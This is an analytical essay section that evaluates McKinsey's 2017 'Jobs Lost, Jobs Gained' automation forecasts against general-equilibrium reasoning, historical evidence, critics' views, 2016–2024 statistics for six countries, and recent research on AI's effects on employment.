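The count of jobs by country fixes economic growth in advance, so it cannot show whether growth would fall short in this way. The McKinsey team ran a second analysis with the firm's Global Growth Model, a general equilibrium model. Such models treat the economy as a set of connected markets and solve for the wages, prices and quantities at which supply meets demand in all of them at once. If displaced clerks start applying for jobs in shops, for example, pay in shops falls, shops hire more people, and households that now earn less also spend less.

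The model has four inputs: the number of workers automation displaces, the amount companies invest in automating, the resulting gain in productivity, and the reemployment rate, which is the share of displaced workers who are back in work within a year. Displacement raises unemployment. Investment creates work almost immediately because people have to build and install the machines. Productivity gains take longer to help because they first have to reach people as income they can spend.

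"Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained" models the United States with 25, 49, 66 and 100 percent of displaced workers finding a job within a year. In all four runs, the economy is at or near full employment by 2030. Full employment still leaves some people unemployed, mostly because they are between jobs. If every displaced worker finds a job within a year, unemployment does not rise and wages grow faster than they would without automation. When reemployment is slow, unemployment stays higher for years, and average wages in 2030 are lower than they would have been.

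A simple calculation, much cruder than McKinsey's model, gives a sense of the sizes. Suppose *D* people lose their jobs to automation each year, and a share *r* of everyone out of work for this reason finds a job within the year. The number still out of work settles at

S = D × (1 − r) / r

The midpoint scenario displaces 39 million American jobs over 16 years, or about 2.4 million a year. At a reemployment rate of 66 percent, about 1.3 million people are out of work at any time. The number rises to 2.5 million at 49 percent and 7.3 million at 25 percent, which would add more than 4 percentage points to the unemployment rate. Even the 7.3 million estimate is probably too low, since the long-term unemployed usually find it harder to get hired.

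The two middle rates match results from a US Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, which asks people who lost a long-held job in the previous three years whether they are working again. In January 2010, just after the financial crisis, 49 percent were, compared with 66 percent in January 2016. The 25 percent run therefore assumes a much lower rate than the one seen after the deepest American recession since the 1930s, and the 100 percent run has no precedent. The match is imperfect because some people in the survey had been looking for nearly three years and others for a few weeks.

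### How independent is the second analysis?

The two methods overlap, so their agreement gives less confidence than it would if they were independent. The Global Growth Model also supplied the GDP forecasts behind the job-creation estimates for four of the six countries. According to the technical appendix, the team used the model to find the growth "needed to return the economy to full employment by 2030".

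In an economy with 100 workers who each produce $50,000 a year, full employment requires a GDP of $5 million. If an economist enters that GDP into a spending model to calculate how many workers are needed to produce it, the model should return about 100. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it gives no reason to expect a GDP of $5 million.

The two analyses disagree about the United States. The trendline count leaves the country 24 million jobs short, while the Global Growth Model brings it back to full employment. Wages must be part of the explanation. They stay fixed in the job count, but in a general equilibrium model they can fall until employers want to hire the people looking for work. Full employment in the Global Growth Model can therefore coexist with considerable harm to workers, as the runs with slow reemployment show.

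The reemployment rate is a bigger problem. "Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained" sets it as an input to the model, but in a real economy it depends heavily on how many vacancies there are. Americans who lost their jobs in 2009 had a harder time finding work because there were far fewer jobs, not because they had become worse at looking. The assumption that 66 percent of displaced workers find a job within a year therefore builds in much of what a skeptic would want the model to demonstrate. A stronger test would make the rate fall when jobs are scarce and then check whether unemployment still came down by 2030.

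The model is more informative about the years before 2030 than about 2030 itself. It gives a plausible account of how slow reemployment could hurt wages and spending even if the labor market eventually recovers. Its finding that the economy returns to full employment deserves much less weight, because the model nearly assumes that result.

### The argument from history

*Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* also argues that earlier technologies created more work than they destroyed. Its main example is the personal computer, which the team estimates destroyed about 3.5 million American jobs after 1980, including typing jobs, and created about 19.3 million, for a net gain of 15.8 million. Around nine-tenths of the new jobs were outside the computer industry, in occupations that use computers, such as call center work and financial analysis.

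The estimate shows how much work came to depend on the computer, but it is weaker evidence that the computer raised total employment by 15.8 million. Without the computer, many of the people who became financial analysts would have worked in other jobs, and some would have analyzed finances on paper. The American labor force grew by about 50 million between 1980 and 2016, mainly because the population grew and more women took paid work, and most of those people would have found jobs in any case. The allowance for new occupations has the same problem.

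A better argument from history is that American farms, factories and offices mechanized throughout the twentieth century, yet unemployment was no higher at the end of the century than at the beginning. This argument needs no estimate for any single invention. Anyone who predicts lasting mass unemployment has to explain why automation would affect employment differently now.

When machines saved people money in the past, people spent much of it on things that only other people could provide. If AI can do most of that new work too, more demand for services may not mean more demand for workers. The history of the tractor and the personal computer doesn't rule this out, because neither could do the jobs that displaced workers moved into.

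Judging by past episodes, the transition may also be long. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American local labor markets between 1990 and 2007 and estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points. Their result covers one kind of machine and a period before modern AI, but it is hard to reconcile with displaced workers finding new jobs within a year.

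### Lund's view and outside criticism

When the study came out, The Star quoted Susan Lund as saying, "'Will there be enough jobs?' is not the right question." Lund was more concerned with how to help the people who lose their jobs. Besides retraining, Lund mentioned career coaching, and transport and childcare for people going to job interviews.

This advice fits the results of the Global Growth Model, which depend heavily on how quickly people return to work. It also suits Germany, which has enough jobs in the midpoint scenario. It suits India less well. Coaching and childcare can help people get to existing jobs, but they would do little about India's trendline shortfall of 81 million jobs, so the number of jobs is still the right question there.

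Lund has since moved to the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies in developing countries. The World Bank's staff biography, *Susan Lund*, lists Lund as the corporation's vice president for economics and private sector development, whose responsibilities include assessing the effects of the corporation's investments.

In *Robo-Apocalypse Cancelled?* (2020), Leslie Willcocks, who studies technology and work, argued that forecasts of net job loss were exaggerated because machines rarely automate whole jobs and organizations adopt them slowly. Willcocks also thought that studies of automation had left out a dramatic increase in the amount of work to be done, and that aging populations and skill shortages might leave many large economies with too few workers.

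If that is right, *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* underestimates demand, but extra work creates jobs only if somebody pays for it. Willcocks's point about slow adoption has held up better than the article's skepticism about how much AI could do.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter replied in *The Robo-Apocalypse Plays Out in the Quality, Not in the Quantity of Work* (2020) that the argument over job numbers distracted from what technology does to the jobs that remain. The objection also applies to McKinsey's model, because it counts a full-time job as one full-time equivalent regardless of its pay or security.

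### The record in the six countries

More than half of the period to 2030 has passed, so the table compares some of the assumptions with official statistics for 2016 to 2024. Growth is the average yearly change in real GDP per head, in percent, and changes in the labor force are in millions. The actual figures are approximate, and later revisions could move the growth rates by a few tenths of a percentage point.

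| Country | Growth, assumed | Growth, actual | Labor force, assumed to 2030 | Labor force, actual to 2024 | Unemployment, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.3 | 1.8 | +15 | +9 | 4.0% |
| Germany | 1.6 | 0.4 | −3 | +2 | 3.4% |
| Japan | 1.0 | 0.6 | −4 | +3 | 2.5% |
| China | 5.5 | 5.2 | −16 | −28 (people in work) | 5.1% (cities) |
| India | 5.4 | 4.4 | +138 | over +100 | 3.2% (year to June) |
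| Mexico | 1.3 | 0.2 | +15 | +7 | 2.7% |

Only the United States economy grew faster than "Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained" assumed. China's growth came close to the assumed rate, while Germany's and Mexico's fell short by more than a percentage point a year. The labor force assumptions were inaccurate for Germany and Japan, where they mattered most. The paper expected both workforces to shrink, which was the only reason it projected a comfortable surplus of jobs in Germany. Instead, immigration enlarged the German workforce, and more women and older people took jobs in Japan.

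Germany and Japan both had very low unemployment in 2024, even though less growth and more workers than assumed should have led them toward a shortage of jobs. Unemployment was low because productivity stagnated, so companies needed more workers to produce a little more output. German GDP and employment each grew by about 5 percent between 2016 and 2024, so output per worker barely changed. In Japan, output per worker fell slightly, partly because people worked shorter hours.

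High employment in Germany and Japan only partly supports *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, which argued that countries could keep people employed while automation greatly raised productivity. Productivity stagnated in both countries, so their experience does not show whether new demand can absorb workers whom machines replace.

Mexico's unemployment rate was lower than the American one, although its economy hardly grew per person. More than half of Mexican workers are in informal jobs, such as street vending, so a shortage of good jobs hardly shows up in the unemployment rate. The same applies to India, where women who report being self-employed or working unpaid on a family farm or in a family business account for much of the increase in the labor force.

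The pandemic makes the growth figures harder to interpret, since all six economies slowed or shrank in 2020 and then rebounded at different speeds. But the pandemic can't account for everything, because German GDP also fell in 2023 and 2024, after the energy crisis.

Even with perfect data, a comparison made before 2030 could test the assumptions much better than the conclusion. The scenarios describe only the end point, and companies may do most of their automating late in the period. No statistical office counts jobs displaced by automation, so low unemployment could mean either that new jobs replaced the old ones or that companies had not yet automated much work. The figures in the table also stop in 2024, before AI agents were doing much office work.

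### Automation has become more capable

*Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* treated understanding natural language as one of the biggest remaining technical challenges. AI has since overcome it. This matters for the balance of jobs lost and gained because language is central to office work, teaching, law and customer service, and the 2017 model projected that automation would advance more slowly in much of that work than in routine physical tasks.

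McKinsey's *Generative AI and the Future of Work in America* (2023) estimated that automation could take over 29.5 percent of American working hours by 2030, compared with 21.5 percent without generative AI. In 2024, McKinsey Global Institute used an updated version of its model to compare the United States with nine large EU economies and the United Kingdom, and estimated that up to 30 percent of hours could be automated by 2030. It still expected demand to grow for health care workers and people in science and technology.

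The 2017 midpoint for the United States was 23 percent. Applying 30 percent to the same labor force gives a rough idea of the difference:

0.30 × 166 million ≈ 50 million displaced jobs

That is 11 million more than before. With the step-up investment and the full allowance for new occupations, the American balance changes from a surplus of 1 million jobs to a shortfall of 10 million:

30 + 10 + 15 − 50 − 15 = −10 million

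This combines a new estimate of displacement with old estimates of everything else, including economic growth, which has been faster than expected. But the original conclusion for the United States depended on a margin of 1 million jobs, and changing one input is enough to eliminate that margin.

In November 2025 the institute's *Agents, Robots, and Us* also revised the estimate of what machines could do in principle, putting it at 57 percent of American working hours. Like the 2017 figure of about half, this is a technical limit, not an estimate for 2030.

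Faster automation should raise incomes as well. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Kristalina Georgieva (2026), the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade. In the four years to 2030, that would make the economy about 2 percent larger than it would otherwise be. If the United States gained as much, and each worker produced the same amount as before, it would need roughly 3 million more workers. In practice it would need fewer, because much of the extra growth would come from each worker producing more.

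### AI and employment so far

Georgieva writes that AI has had no apparent effect on the overall job market, but that it is changing the nature of work and will probably change it faster in the future. About 40 percent of jobs worldwide, and 60 percent in advanced economies, are exposed to AI, meaning it could do or assist with a substantial part of the work. In Asia and the Pacific, demand for workers has fallen by about 10 percent in highly exposed occupations, while demand for people who can use AI has grown.

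The American evidence is mixed. Using ADP payroll records, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the most AI-exposed occupations relative to others. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a 2026 review, reports that exposure made little difference for older workers in those data. It contrasts these results with Eckhardt and Goldschlag's finding, from a public household survey, that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations.

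Both findings could be right. The household survey is too small to follow narrow age groups closely. It also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked as a programmer cannot be counted as an unemployed programmer. If companies keep experienced staff and hire fewer beginners, exposed occupations can have low unemployment and still be very hard to enter.

AI may not be the main cause. Brookings also covers research by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations but that the decline began in 2022. US interest rates started rising in March of that year, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of it. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic. AI could still have contributed increasingly since then.

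Researchers at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research see no "jobs apocalypse" so far, but they find some evidence that AI is reducing demand for young white-collar workers. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, after rising by 1.6 percentage points. Human resources executives report that companies are merging roles and avoiding new hires more than they are dismissing people.

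That pattern falls outside the reemployment scenarios. The Global Growth Model tracks workers who lose a job, and its central variable is how soon they find another. A company that stops recruiting junior analysts displaces nobody in this sense, so the reemployment rate could remain high while young people wait longer for their first job. In each of the government's surveys from 2016 to 2024, between 65 and 70 percent of Americans who had lost a long-held job were working again. That is reassuring about experienced workers, but the figure excludes people who have never been hired.

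Pay may fall before employment does. At the IMF and World Bank meetings in October 2026, Georgieva called AI's net effect on jobs positive because people who profit from the boom spend money on services, but added that "services don't pay a lot". *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that young people who would once have gone into routine professional work might serve coffee instead. Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem compared this with the growth of international trade, which made the world richer while millions of people lost their livelihoods. A graduate who takes a full-time job in a café counts as fully employed in McKinsey's balance of jobs lost and gained.
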